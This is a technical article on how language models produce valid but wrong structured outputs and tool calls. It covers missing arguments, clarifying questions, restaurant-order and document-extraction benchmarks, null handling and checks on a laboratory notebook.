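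These shares can't be used to rank the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest share of unknown values but made only 235 faulty calls, compared with 13,180 for GPT-5-mini, because it usually gave up after about one call when it failed.

As a simple remedy, Maekawa and colleagues had each call return the new value along with a list of every value found so far. The list added no new information and even repeated wrong values from earlier mistakes, but it raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks that required five functions. It did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, one of which got slightly worse. At least for GPT-5, part of the problem seems to have been keeping track of the values it already had.

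Real agents may make this mistake less often, because real tools have meaningful names and it is harder to confuse a time with a hotel's location than to confuse two three-digit numbers. Newer models also handle longer tasks than GPT-5 did. Even so, a wrapper that restates known values is easy to add and test.

### How one wrong argument spreads

Xiong and colleagues also classified the ways arguments go wrong. Three annotators read records of ToolLLaMA's calls and revised their categories until they agreed almost perfectly. They ended up with five types of error, only some of which break a schema.

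| Type | Example | Would an enforced schema stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The user asks about the likely gender of an Alex from the United States, and the call omits the country | Only if the country is a required field |
| Redundant information | The user asks for jobs in the tech industry, and the call limits the search to the United States | No |
| Hallucinated name | The user wants page 5 of a forum, and the call uses a parameter called `page_size` that does not exist | Yes |
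| Task deviation | The user wants three papers on dark matter, and the call asks for papers numbered "0,1,2,3" | Only if the schema sets a pattern for paper numbers |
| Specification mismatch | The user wants worldwide search trends for Bitcoin, and the call sets the region to "world", which the tool does not support | Only if the schema lists the permitted regions |

Xiong and colleagues compare these errors to the butterfly effect, in which a small disturbance has large consequences later. More than half of the failed runs contained more than one type of error. Most types tended to appear together with task deviation, redundant information most strongly. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as one failure causing another, but errors in the same run may also have a common cause, such as a confusing request.

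Single runs show more clearly how an error can spread. When the tool rejected "world" in the Bitcoin example, the model tried "COUNTRY" and then "US". The tool rejected those too, and the model reported that it couldn't retrieve the data. If the tool had accepted "US", the user might well have received American results for a question about the world. In the Alex example, the error did reach the user. The model gave a 95% probability that Alex is male, without mentioning that the estimate didn't take the country into account.

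GPT-5 made a similar mistake in one of the runs that Maekawa and colleagues describe. Its ninth call needed a number that its fifth call had correctly returned, but it used the output of an irrelevant function instead. Because a wrong input produces a random number and no error, any later call that relies on the result is also wrong. A tool that rejects bad values at least keeps the mistake from spreading to later calls, so Xiong and colleagues recommend clearer error messages that help a model correct its call.

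They also found that usage examples in a tool's documentation reduced failures when the request lacked information. But if the model copies "US" from an example, the call will succeed even though the user hasn't chosen a country.

### Ways to make an agent ask

Some developers force the model to call a tool at every step, which prevents it from replying with a question. They can solve this by making the question a tool. For Bob's points, the call might look like this:

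```json
{
  "name": "ask_user",
  "arguments": {
    "missing": ["passenger_id"],
    "question": "What is Bob's passenger ID?"
  }
}
```

The program shows the question to the user, waits, and returns the answer to the model as the tool's result. The tool works as an escape value for a whole call, so a developer should check that the model uses it when a parameter is missing.

Wang and colleagues use ordinary code, rather than the model, to decide when to ask the user for missing information. Their model writes a function call after every message and leaves blank whatever the user hasn't said. The code compares the call with the function's definition, finds the blanks and triggers a question about them. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to work this way and another to decide when to ask. In 100 conversations judged by people, the version with code succeeded 84% of the time and the other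 68%. With so few conversations, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 28 percentage points. The method also relies on the model to leave the blanks, since the code would accept an invented value such as "123456789".

Another approach is to train models on requests with deliberate gaps. Greenstein and colleagues generate a complete function call, then write a matching request that omits one or more required arguments, such as "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow" with no destination. The correct response in these examples is to make no call. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) also includes the assistant's question about the missing arguments and the turns that follow. In one example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest. The assistant asks for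 the down payment and the loan length, learns that they are $8,000 and 60 months, and only then calls the calculator.

Crouse and colleagues tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark with a category for conversations in which a parameter is missing. The table compares the models' scores in that category with their scores on the benchmark's ordinary conversations.

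| Model | Ordinary conversations | Missing parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 61.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 39.5% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 43.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| Granite 4.1 3B after training | 39.5% | 16.5% |

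Training helped Llama and Qwen a lot, but it raised scores more on ordinary conversations than on those with a missing parameter. Granite gained 11 points on the ordinary conversations and lost 2.5 on the others. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 tasks per category. Granite's loss is therefore about five tasks and may be chance, but the model plainly didn't get better at handling missing parameters.

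Crouse and colleagues also trained a model without the examples of clarifying questions and failed tool calls. Its score fell from 22% to 19% on missing parameters and from 41% to 35% on ordinary conversations. The examples seem to help the model in conversations generally, with little sign that they specifically teach it to ask for missing parameters. The commercial models in the table are more than a year old, and their successors may do considerably better.

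### When a question is worth asking

One objection is that an agent that always asks for missing arguments is useless. People use assistants to save effort and don't spell everything out. In the logs that Wang and colleagues studied, 76% of requests were shorter than ten tokens. An agent that strictly followed CONFETTI's definition would ask a user in Boston for the airport code.

Alkhouli and colleagues found that models err in both directions. The models, especially Llama 3.1 70B, often called a function where the linguists had asked a question or given information, but they also asked or explained where the linguists had made the call. A fair test therefore has to include requests where asking is wrong. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by putting up to four related tasks into one conversation. Some need a clarifying question before the call, while others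 need an immediate call or just a reply.

Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be right and how much a wrong one costs. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong value and *q* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking pays if

$$(1 - p)\,L > q$$

Suppose a question takes the user ten seconds to answer. If a weather forecast for the wrong city wastes twenty seconds, the agent should ask only when its guess is more likely wrong than right. If a flight booked for the wrong date takes an hour to sort out, it should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds about 0.3%. Many cases fall between these, and the agent can often state its assumption and go ahead, as long as the user can still undo the action.

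The objection doesn't apply to Bob's passenger number. A made-up ID is almost certain to be wrong, so it saves no time. A developer can specify that only the user or the account system may supply such parameters, and have the program reject any call in which the model supplied them.

Often the parameter shouldn't be there. Wang and colleagues' instructions for generating tools include a rule that an app for personal use should not require a personal ID, because the user has already logged in. The airline function breaks that rule. If the program took the passenger number from Bob's account, the model wouldn't have to fill it in or ask him for it.

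## Restaurant orders that parse but must not be executed

A tool call can have a real value for every argument and still be wrong to execute. Restaurant orders produce many such cases. A customer may ask for a dish that has sold out, or mention a nut allergy and then choose a dish with nuts. Li's 2026 benchmark, OrderBench, tests how well language models turn such requests into objects that an ordering system can execute.

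OrderBench contains 300 orders in ten categories, all for a restaurant with a seven-item menu, and each order has a hand-coded right answer. Four open models processed every order twice, once with the schema in the prompt and once with the provider's strict mode enforcing it, which makes 2,400 calls. Code does the scoring, and it keeps several scores apart. (A modifier is a change to a dish, such as extra avocado or no onions.)

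| Score | An output passes if |
|---|---|
| JSON validity | the text parses as JSON |
| Schema validity | a validator accepts the object |
| Status | the model made the right decision about whether the order can go ahead |
| Exact items | the items match the hand-coded answer exactly |
| Constraints | the customer's conditions, such as an allergy, survive in the output |

Li also measures unsafe acceptance, when the model accepts an order that the restaurant must not execute. A single error rate that included needless refusals would obscure how often the more serious error occurs, since an unsafe acceptance can send peanuts to someone with an allergy, while a needless refusal loses a sale.

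### Two bowls, one avocado

The order "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado" tests the scope of a modifier, meaning which dishes the modifier applies to. In simplified form, the right object has a separate entry for each bowl:

```json
{
  "status": "accepted",
  "items": [
    { "item": "vegan_bowl", "quantity": 1, "modifiers": ["avocado"] },
    { "item": "vegan_bowl", "quantity": 1, "modifiers": [] }
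  ]
}
```

A model can easily write this instead:

```json
{
  "status": "accepted",
  "items": [
    { "item": "vegan_bowl", "quantity": 2, "modifiers": ["avocado"] }
  ]
}
```

The second object parses, satisfies the schema and has the right status, since the restaurant can make both bowls. It fails only when the verifier compares the items with the hand-coded answer, which has one bowl with avocado and one without. The object has two bowls with avocado.

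A working restaurant has no hand-coded answer for the verifier to use. It could check the object against its menu, but if the menu offers avocado as an extra, an order with avocado on both bowls would pass even if that isn't what the customer ordered. The customer can catch the mistake if the program reads the order back as "two vegan bowls, both with avocado". The program should build that sentence from the object, because if the model writes the summary, it may repeat the customer's own words and hide the error.

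### Valid orders with the wrong content

GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest of the four models, produced schema-valid output for every order in both modes, so strict mode had no format errors to fix. Its semantic success (the share of orders with correct content) was about the same in the two modes, at 83.0% and 81.3%. The difference is five orders out of 300, which could easily be due to chance.

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, also reached 100% schema validity in strict mode, but its semantic success was 2.0% (six of 300 orders) and its unsafe acceptance rate was 41.7%.

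Strict mode significantly lowered unsafe acceptance for the two weakest models, but not for the other two. Enforcement therefore doesn't simply turn broken output into dangerous output. It may have led the weak models to use a status for declined orders that they rarely wrote without it, but the rates alone can't confirm this. Even in strict mode, Gemma's unsafe acceptance rate was far too high for use in a kitchen.

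GPT-OSS 120B still got 17 to 19% of orders wrong, but its errors were almost never unsafe, which probably matters more to an operator than the error rate. The other errors might be needless refusals or differences in the list of items, and a restaurant can usually put those right with an apology.

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, also separated errors that a program can detect from errors it can't. They trained two models with fewer than a billion parameters each to turn spoken-style pizza orders into structured ones, and tested them on 1,357 orders written by people. They call an output a silent error if it parses but doesn't match what the customer said. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-0.8B with three of the six output formats they compared.

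| Output format | Correct | Silent error | Does not parse | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| The dataset's own nested brackets | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Plain words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Constrained decoding could help only with the 0.3% of JSON outputs that don't parse. The word format, in which an order looks like `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni`, produced the fewest wrong orders that still parsed. About half of its faulty outputs failed to parse, a warning that constrained decoding would remove. Both models are tiny and the dataset covers only pizza and drinks, so the advantage of plain words may shrink in larger models.

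### Knowledge that the schema does not hold

Allergen and dietary conflicts were among the categories where the models tested in OrderBench failed. Suppose a customer with a nut allergy orders pasta with pesto. A valid object can list "nuts" under allergies and the pasta under items, because each field is correct on its own. A program needs the recipe to detect the conflict and reject the order.

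A developer could add rules to the schema based on each dish's ingredients. With seven dishes, a handful of conditional rules could cover cases such as banning the pasta whenever the list of allergies contains nuts. But if the model leaves the allergy out of its output, the order for pasta still satisfies every rule. The restaurant would also have to update the schema whenever the kitchen changed a recipe.

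Whether a dish is available depends on the state of the kitchen at the time of the order. A schema that lists the whole menu accepts a dish that sold out ten minutes ago. An enum rebuilt for each request could exclude that dish, but the model may then substitute another, such as a salad for a soup, unless the schema also has a status for orders the restaurant can't fill.

A customer's sentence doesn't always make clear which items a modifier applies to. In "two burgers and a salad, no onions", "no onions" could apply to the salad or to the whole order. No stock list or recipe can settle that, so the program has to ask the customer.

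"Peanuts" and "no peanuts" can both produce valid orders, and a model that drops the "no" reverses the request. In the pizza experiment, negation errors made up 34% of the silent JSON errors and affected about 5% of all orders, compared with 0.2% in the word format. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the word format lets the model write "no onions" just as customers say it, while the other formats require it to translate the phrase into a special marker.

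The word format's most common remaining error was the wrong number of pizzas or drinks. A companion paper, *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026), gives two examples from a version of the model that runs in a web browser. In one, the customer's coke is missing from the ticket. In the other, two pizzas have become one, with "small" as a topping. A schema that lists the permitted toppings would catch the second error, but it would accept the order without the coke, because many correct orders don't include one. The browser version got 49 of the 1,357 orders silently wrong, and another 111 failed visibly.

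### How far the results carry

Exact matching makes the models in OrderBench look somewhat worse than they are. If a schema has a field for notes, a model might order two vegan bowls and add "avocado on one only". The kitchen would make the right food, but the items wouldn't match the hand-coded answer. The error rate of GPT-OSS 120B is therefore an upper estimate of how often a customer would be unhappy with an order from this test. Harmless differences probably don't explain much of Gemma's 98% error rate, though, given how often it accepted orders it should have stopped.

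The benchmark could be easier or harder than real ordering. Its synthetic menu has seven items, which are easier to keep apart than two hundred. But real customers tend to ask for ordinary things, and the benchmark fills whole categories with allergies and missing dishes, so it contains far more hard cases than a restaurant would usually see. The 41.7% is therefore not an estimate of the share of a restaurant's orders that would be dangerous.

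Each order in OrderBench is also a single message, so the benchmark can't detect problems that arise over several messages. In real conversations, a customer can add a condition after the model has filled the cart. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used generated conversations of five to nine turns to study a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions having just remembered a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. The agent has to check the allergy against drinks it added several messages earlier. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems across the conversations, eight of which mainly concerned keeping track of the cart, the quantities or what the customer was referring to.

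None of the four models is a frontier model of late 2026. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), which asks agents to assemble a basket of products within a budget and apply coupons. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result but failed nearly 40% of the tasks, even though it scored above 83% on both the meaning of the request and the shop's rules, and above 90% on the quality of its responses. If the errors are independent, these scores multiply to about 0.62 (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.90), which is close to its overall success rate. Relations between items caused the most failures, followed by quantities, which suggests that the problem with the two bowls isn't limited to small models. Newer models may do better, but nobody seems to have run them on OrderBench.

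*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) ran eight open models through 100 shopping trials each. A GPT-OSS model filled the cart exactly right in 54% of trials, and the best model did so in 57%. About 95% of what GPT-OSS put in the cart belonged there, but it found only 74% of the products it should have bought. This fits its record in OrderBench, where it was often wrong but rarely unsafe. Qwen3.5-35B found 85% of the right products but also bought more wrong ones, which a customer would have to return.

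### Refusing to execute

Li's advice is to treat structured output as an interface layer, add domain verification, and refuse to execute an order when verification fails. In a restaurant, this could take four steps:

1. The model writes the order in strict mode, so that the program can read it.
2. The program validates the object against the schema anyway, because providers list exceptions to their guarantees.
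3. A domain verifier checks the dishes, modifiers, stock and allergens against the restaurant's own data.
4. The program sends the order to the kitchen only if every check passes. Otherwise it asks the customer or a member of staff.

Engineers call the last step failing closed. A system that fails open lets the order through when, for example, the allergen database doesn't respond.

OrderBench recommends such a verifier without testing its effect on a working agent. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using an airline customer service benchmark whose booking tools accept any well-formed call, including cancellations that the airline's rules forbid. They put four checks in front of the tools. Each check reads the proposed call and the database, then either allows the call or returns a reason for blocking it. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6%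 to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result comes from a single set of runs, and the confidence interval for the gain reaches almost to zero.

The checks varied widely in quality. An audit of a slightly larger set found that the cancellation check blocked 161 calls and was right every time. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of which belong to the correct solution. A blocked agent may also fail to find another way to complete the task. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept triggering the same check and failed all five attempts.

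Reddy, Challaram and Basu chose to fail open, so if a check crashes, the call goes ahead. They wanted to avoid blocking good calls because of bugs in their own code. That is a reasonable choice for a research benchmark, and perhaps for a baggage fee, but a poor one for an allergy, because the unchecked order may contain nuts.

Failing closed also blocks some valid orders. Ahmed and colleagues trained their pizza models to refuse anything that wasn't purely an order. The models refused at least 95.9% of off-menu requests, chatter and gibberish, but also 2.1 to 10.1% of genuine orders, depending on the model and format. Many of the refused orders were chattier than the training data, such as "i'm having a bunch of people over tonight so i need five pizzas". With the word format, the Qwen model refused 6.1% of orders that contained a greeting, "please" or "thanks", compared with 2.6% of the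 others.

A restaurant can keep most of those customers if it follows a refusal with a question or sends them to a person at the counter. A check on stock and allergens is also less likely than a model to refuse an order because of polite wording, since it reads only the finished object. It will miss whatever the model left out, so the restaurant still needs the customer to confirm the order as the program recorded it.

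## Document extraction: wrong values, false nulls and empty lists

Wrong or missing values in data extracted from a long filing are harder to notice than a missing coke in an order read back to a customer, because often nobody has read the filing closely. To measure these errors, researchers have to prepare the correct values themselves and compare the model's record with them field by field.

### Value Accuracy

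Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models this way. They used 5,000 records from Wikipedia passages, 209 from pages of PDF files and 115 from meetings. The models received the pages and meetings as text transcripts, so the scores don't depend on how well a model reads a scan or understands speech. Each task supplied the source, a question and a schema, and the model had to answer in JSON.

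The main score is Value Accuracy. A program breaks the correct record into individual values and gives each one a path, such as `directors.0.nationality` for the nationality of the first director. Let *G* be the set of these paths, *c(p)* the correct value at path *p*, and *m(p)* the model's value there. Then

$$\text{Value Accuracy} = \frac{|\{p \in G : m(p) = c(p)\}|}{|G|}$$

In an example from the paper, the correct record for the film director Hal Ashby has three values: his name, the nationality "American", and `false` for whether he is alive. A model writes "United States" as the nationality but gets the other two values right. The model's record satisfies the schema, and its Value Accuracy is 66.7%.

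The table shows the model with the highest Value Accuracy on each source.

| Source | Best model | Schema-valid | Value Accuracy | Records with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Transcribed pages | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | under 1% |

On the Wikipedia passages, most models matched the schema almost every time. GPT-5.4 matched it in 99.97% of records but got every value right in fewer than half of them. The meetings were also harder to format, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the schema in 14% of them.

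A record that breaks the schema scores zero for all its values, so both wrong values and format failures lower Value Accuracy. Dividing Value Accuracy by the share of valid records gives the accuracy on valid records alone. When Singh and colleagues had the vendors enforce the schema in a small test on the meeting tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's Value Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%, and its share of valid records rose from 86.0% to 95.6%. Enforcement therefore made more of Gemini's records usable but barely changed its accuracy on valid records, which went from 27.6% to 28.2%. For the other two models tested, accuracy on valid records changed by less than one point.

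### What exact matching counts as an error

Some of these errors would mislead anyone who used the data. The participants in one meeting gave their target market as "15 to 35 years", and a model wrote "25 to 35". Other errors are differences in wording. "First of December" counts as wrong when the answer key has "December 1st", and so does an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:".

Value Accuracy also depends on the order of a list, because each item's position is part of its path. If a model lists two directors correctly but in reverse order, their names count as wrong, and so do their nationalities if they differ. Singh and colleagues defend this for receipts and timelines, where the order carries information, but the order of a set of directors carries none.

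They also report a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words. It raises the best result on meetings from 23.7% to 46.4%, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from differences in wording, although shared words are a poor guide to meaning. The score's formula gives the wrong age range 57% of the credit but gives "United States" none as a match for "American".

The reported scores penalise missing entries more than the formula suggests. Suppose a correct record has five values: the names and nationalities of two directors, and whether they share a nationality. A model leaves out the second director but gets the other three values right, so the formula gives 60%. The scoring program also compares the paths in the model's output with those in the correct record, which gives an F1 of 0.75. On the Wikipedia records, an F1 below 0.95 reduces the whole record's score to zero.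 On transcribed pages and meetings the reduction is smaller, and this record would score 0.60 × (0.75/0.90)², or about 42%.

Singh and colleagues attribute the low scores on meetings to longer sources, which average about 7,400 tokens compared with 900 for the Wikipedia passages. But the questions also differ. Many are about decisions or tasks that people discussed over several minutes, and two careful readers would probably word the answers differently, so the 23.7% is a poor estimate of how often a model misunderstands a meeting. The transcripts also came from people, and speech recognition would add errors that lower the score.

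Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose model, Interfaze-Beta, ranked sixth overall, so they haven't obviously tilted the test in its favour. Their use of Gemini 2.5 Flash to help prepare the answers may be a bigger source of bias, because exact matching favours any model whose wording remains in the answer key. The tests ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. An earlier benchmark, *StructEval* (2025), covered 18 output formats and 44 types of task, but Singh and colleagues class it as a test of format rather than of values.

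### Value, null and absent

A field that lacks a value can do so in more than one way. Suppose a program extracts the guarantor from a loan agreement, meaning the company that pays if the borrower can't. A schema that makes the field optional and allows null accepts all of these records:

```json
{ "guarantor": "Northgate Holdings" }
{ "guarantor": null }
{ }
```

The null should mean that the model searched the agreement and found no guarantor. But a model can also return null if it didn't check the appendix that names one, or if it reached its length limit after page 60. An empty list, such as `"guarantors": []`, is ambiguous in the same way.

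Omitting the field could convey one of these meanings, with null reserved for "looked and found nothing". Few models or programs follow this convention, and OpenAI's strict mode rules it out by making every field required, so null has to cover all three situations.

Two benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, handle missing values differently. Contextual AI, a company that builds document software, published one in February 2026. LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service called LlamaExtract, published the other in July.

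| The document has | The output has | February | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | No value | Omission | Lowers precision and recall |
| No value | A value | Hallucination | Lowers precision and recall |
| No value | Null | Correct | Correct |
| 100 records | 30 of them | Lowers recall | Lowers recall |

The February *ExtractBench* distinguishes a null from an absent field. It also separates omission from hallucination, because omission loses true information while hallucination introduces false information. A false null fits its general definition of omission, although the formal rule mentions only an absent field. The main results report how many outputs were valid and how many fields passed, but don't give totals for omissions or hallucinations.

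The July *ExtractBench* treats an absent field as a null. It gives credit for a correct null, so a system that fills in blank fields loses points. But it penalizes a false null as much as an invented value, so a system scores higher on average by guessing whenever its best guess is more likely to be right than the field is to be blank.

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7. The field isn't blank, so a null always scores zero, while a guess is right about half the time. An accounts department might well prefer the null, because a clerk can then check the form, whereas a wrong digit goes straight into the ledger.

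### Why 4.6% mostly measures missing output

The February *ExtractBench* gave each of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 35 PDF documents. Of the 210 outputs, 107 were valid, and 4.6% of the fields passed. Singh and colleagues quote the 4.6% in their own paper as a field-level pass rate, and readers could easily take it as a measure of how often models extract the wrong value.

Most of the failed field checks come from a single schema. Seven company filings required 369 fields each, and no model produced valid output for any of them. Checks on these filings make up 84% of the total, and all of them counted as failures. Without these filings, 28.0% of fields passed. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed, though valid outputs came mostly from the easier documents.

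Turning on the vendors' structured-output modes reduced the number of valid outputs from 107 to 77. All three vendors rejected the résumé schema, which alone eliminated 26 valid outputs. A vendor's guarantee of valid output applies only to schemas that the vendor accepts. A program can at least detect and report this kind of failure. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may handle the long schemas.

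### Lists that stop early

A list that ends too soon produces no error. The July *ExtractBench* shows how to detect the missing rows when the right answer is known. It contains 370 business documents totaling 4,869 pages, including a list of unclaimed property with 26,725 rows. The scoring program finds the best match between extracted and correct records, regardless of their order, then computes precision and recall over individual values, so missing rows lower recall.

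Suppose a filing lists 100 creditors with four values each, and a model returns only the first 30 creditors. If all 120 returned values are correct, precision is 100%, but recall is 120/400, or 30%. If another model returns all 100 creditors but gets 280 of the 400 values wrong, precision and recall are both 30%. Wrong values lower both measures equally, while missing records lower only recall, so recall far below precision suggests a truncated list.

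The table gives the averages for the 20 documents longer than 50 pages.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 71.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.7% | 26.5% |
| Extend Max Context | 51.2% | 51.5% |

Most of what Gemini 3.5 Flash returned was right, but it left out most of the data the schema specified. On documents of up to ten pages, however, its precision and recall were almost equal, at 88.2% and 87.7%. The models here stopped before the end of long lists, whereas those in Barali and Paudel's study padded short lists to reach a minimum.

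Extend's two scores are low but equal, which suggests a different failure. Extend timed out on ten documents, and a document that a system doesn't return scores zero on both measures. If nine of the ten were among the 20 long documents, they would account for 45 of the roughly 49 points lost. An operator would notice a time-out but could easily miss a list that stops at row 900.

Across all documents, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus had the highest F1 at 95.6%, followed by Codex at 93.6%, Claude Code at 87.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 79.8%. The ranking deserves some caution because LlamaIndex built the test and sells the winning product, and Codex ran at low reasoning effort. These concerns apply less to the gap between precision and recall, which is measured within a single system.

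### Incomplete work that counts as finished

Codex ran as an agent, so it could open the file, write scripts and inspect its results. It had instructions to list every relevant row, use a script for large tables, and check that its output was valid JSON before stopping. The July *ExtractBench* reports a 100% success rate for Codex in its table of operational failures because Codex returned a result for all 370 documents, but Codex's recall on the long documents was 78.6%.

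Claude Code failed to return a usable result for 34 documents, mostly because their schemas or contents exceeded a limit. Codex would have looked much better to someone who monitored only completed tasks, but Claude Code's results were more complete on the long documents.

The check in Codex's instructions covers only syntax, so it accepts a list of any length, including an empty one. LlamaIndex evidently expected empty lists from the models it called directly, because it instructed them, "do not return an empty list when rows are present". Gemini 3.5 Flash still missed about three quarters of the values in long documents. The scores don't distinguish empty lists from short ones.

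False nulls and missing records are harder to review than wrong values. A system can cite where it found a value. On the July benchmark, which scores these citations, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus reached an F1 of 84.9% for correct values cited to the right page and 46.4% for correct values cited to the exact words. A null has no source to cite, so a reviewer has to look everywhere the value might be to confirm it. When annotators marked the source of each value on the scanned forms, about 16% of fields received no mark of their own, mostly because the form left them blank.

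In *HUGO-CS*, Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected experimental results from papers on cold spraying, a way of building up metal parts from powder. Extracting the data from one paper by hand took them 91 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 minutes for a language model. Because models omit and invent results, the team built a system that sends the riskiest outputs to a person and keeps the rest, so an omission in a paper that the system rates as low-risk will stay in the dataset.

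To find suspicious nulls with less work, LlamaIndex ran several extraction systems on each scanned form when it prepared its answer key. If most systems returned null for a field but one returned a value, LlamaIndex checked the field further against the page. A majority vote would have discarded that value. This rule makes sense when systems usually err by overlooking values, but it can't help when every system misses the same one.

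### Documented as absent, or never mentioned

A schema can spell out part of what null leaves unclear. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, studied discharge summaries, the reports that a hospital writes when a patient leaves. The schema had 17 flags for matters such as shock, cognitive impairment and fall risk. Each flag took one of three values:

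- `yes` if the summary states that the feature is present
- `no` if the summary explicitly rules it out
- `not_documented` if the summary doesn't mention it

The last is an escape value like `insufficient_evidence` in PhantomFill, but here the schema also has to distinguish it from a plain "no". The difference matters to a hospital that wants to know whether staff assessed a patient's fall risk at all, because a "no" implies that someone considered the risk and a record that doesn't mention it does not.

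Murin had no human answer key and measured how far the results moved when one choice changed. Three prompts asked for the same schema as continuous instructions, as a search for evidence, and as a questionnaire. Each ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, and on the full GPT-5.4. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

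Here *p_o* is the observed share of matching answers and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most flags are `not_documented` for most patients. If two prompts each return `not_documented` for 90% of patients and `yes` for the rest, their answers would match for 82% of patients by chance. An observed agreement of 94% then gives a kappa of only (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.67.

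The table shows the median agreement on 1,500 summaries. In the last column, Murin merged `no` and `not_documented` in the existing answers.

| What changed | Three values | `no` and `not_documented` merged |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with the small model | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| The prompt, with the full model | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| The model, with the same prompt | 0.32–0.43 | 0.68–0.70 |

In a larger set of 6,500 summaries, only 1.9% of the disagreements between prompts were between `yes` and `no`, while 68.6% were between `no` and `not_documented`. The questionnaire seems to have been especially likely to make the model treat missing information as a finding. When a summary contained no assessment of a patient's mental state, the model recorded the state as "intact" more often with the questionnaire than with the evidence-first prompt.

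The full model was no more consistent than the small model on the three-way flags overall, and it was much less consistent on some. For acute kidney injury, its kappa across prompts was 39.7 points below the small model's, but 6.1 points above it after `no` and `not_documented` were merged. Murin at one point attributes such reversals to the small model confusing these two values. But the merger must have helped the full model more, which implies that the full model confused them more.

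Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt, and this was also true for another field, the main reason for admission, which the models chose from 47 categories. Switching from the small model to the full one changed the category for 46 to 48% of patients. Changing the prompt changed it for about 12% with the full model and 26 to 32% with the small one. Murin then ran the small model on 331,793 summaries. If the same proportion held, the full model would have given about 150,000 admissions a different main reason. A hospital that compares results from year to year should therefore keep the same model version or rerun the old summaries with the new one.

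These figures measure consistency, and two prompts can agree on a wrong answer. They also come from one hospital's records and one vendor's models. Merging two categories always removes some disagreements, so the higher agreement doesn't prove the merged answers are better. Merging also brings back the problem with null, because "not yes" covers both patients a doctor assessed and patients nobody assessed.

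Murin suggests keeping the distinction but moving it into a separate field. The main flag would record whether the feature is present, and the other field would record whether the summary mentions it. A developer could also require a quotation for every `no`, since that value is correct only if words in the summary rule the feature out. Checking `not_documented` would still require someone to read the whole summary.

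## Errors in use: a laboratory notebook and a contract review

Daily work has no answer key, unlike a benchmark, so reports from working systems can show that an error occurs and gets past the existing checks, but rarely how often this happens. People are also more likely to write up failures than the many records that were entered without trouble.

### A coating 319.4 metres thick

*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes a materials laboratory whose notebook takes entries from both people and language-model agents. In seven months of 2026, the notebook received 7,710 writes, 26% of them through the interface the agents use. It stores each numerical value in its own row, with an optional tolerance (margin of error) and one of 36 value types, which specify the physical quantity and its standard unit.

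One row gave the thickness of a coating as 319.4, with the unit set to metres and a tolerance of 15.3. The person who entered it probably meant nanometres, since a coating in a later study measured 316 to 358 nanometres. The row accepts any floating-point number, so it would have accepted the same value from an agent. A JSON schema that requires only `type: number` would accept it too.

Penkov and Shen later added a rule that compares each tolerance with its value. For a value *v* and a tolerance *t*, an entry passes if

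$$\frac{|v|}{1000} \le t \le |v|$$

The audit that turned up the coating also found two tolerances on the wrong scale. The table applies the rule to all three entries.

| Value | Tolerance | Tolerance divided by value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 319.4 m | 15.3 | 0.048 | Passes |
| 2.28 × 10⁻⁵ m | 0.060 | about 2,600 | Flagged |
| 1.49 × 10⁻⁷ m | 10 | about 67 million | Flagged |

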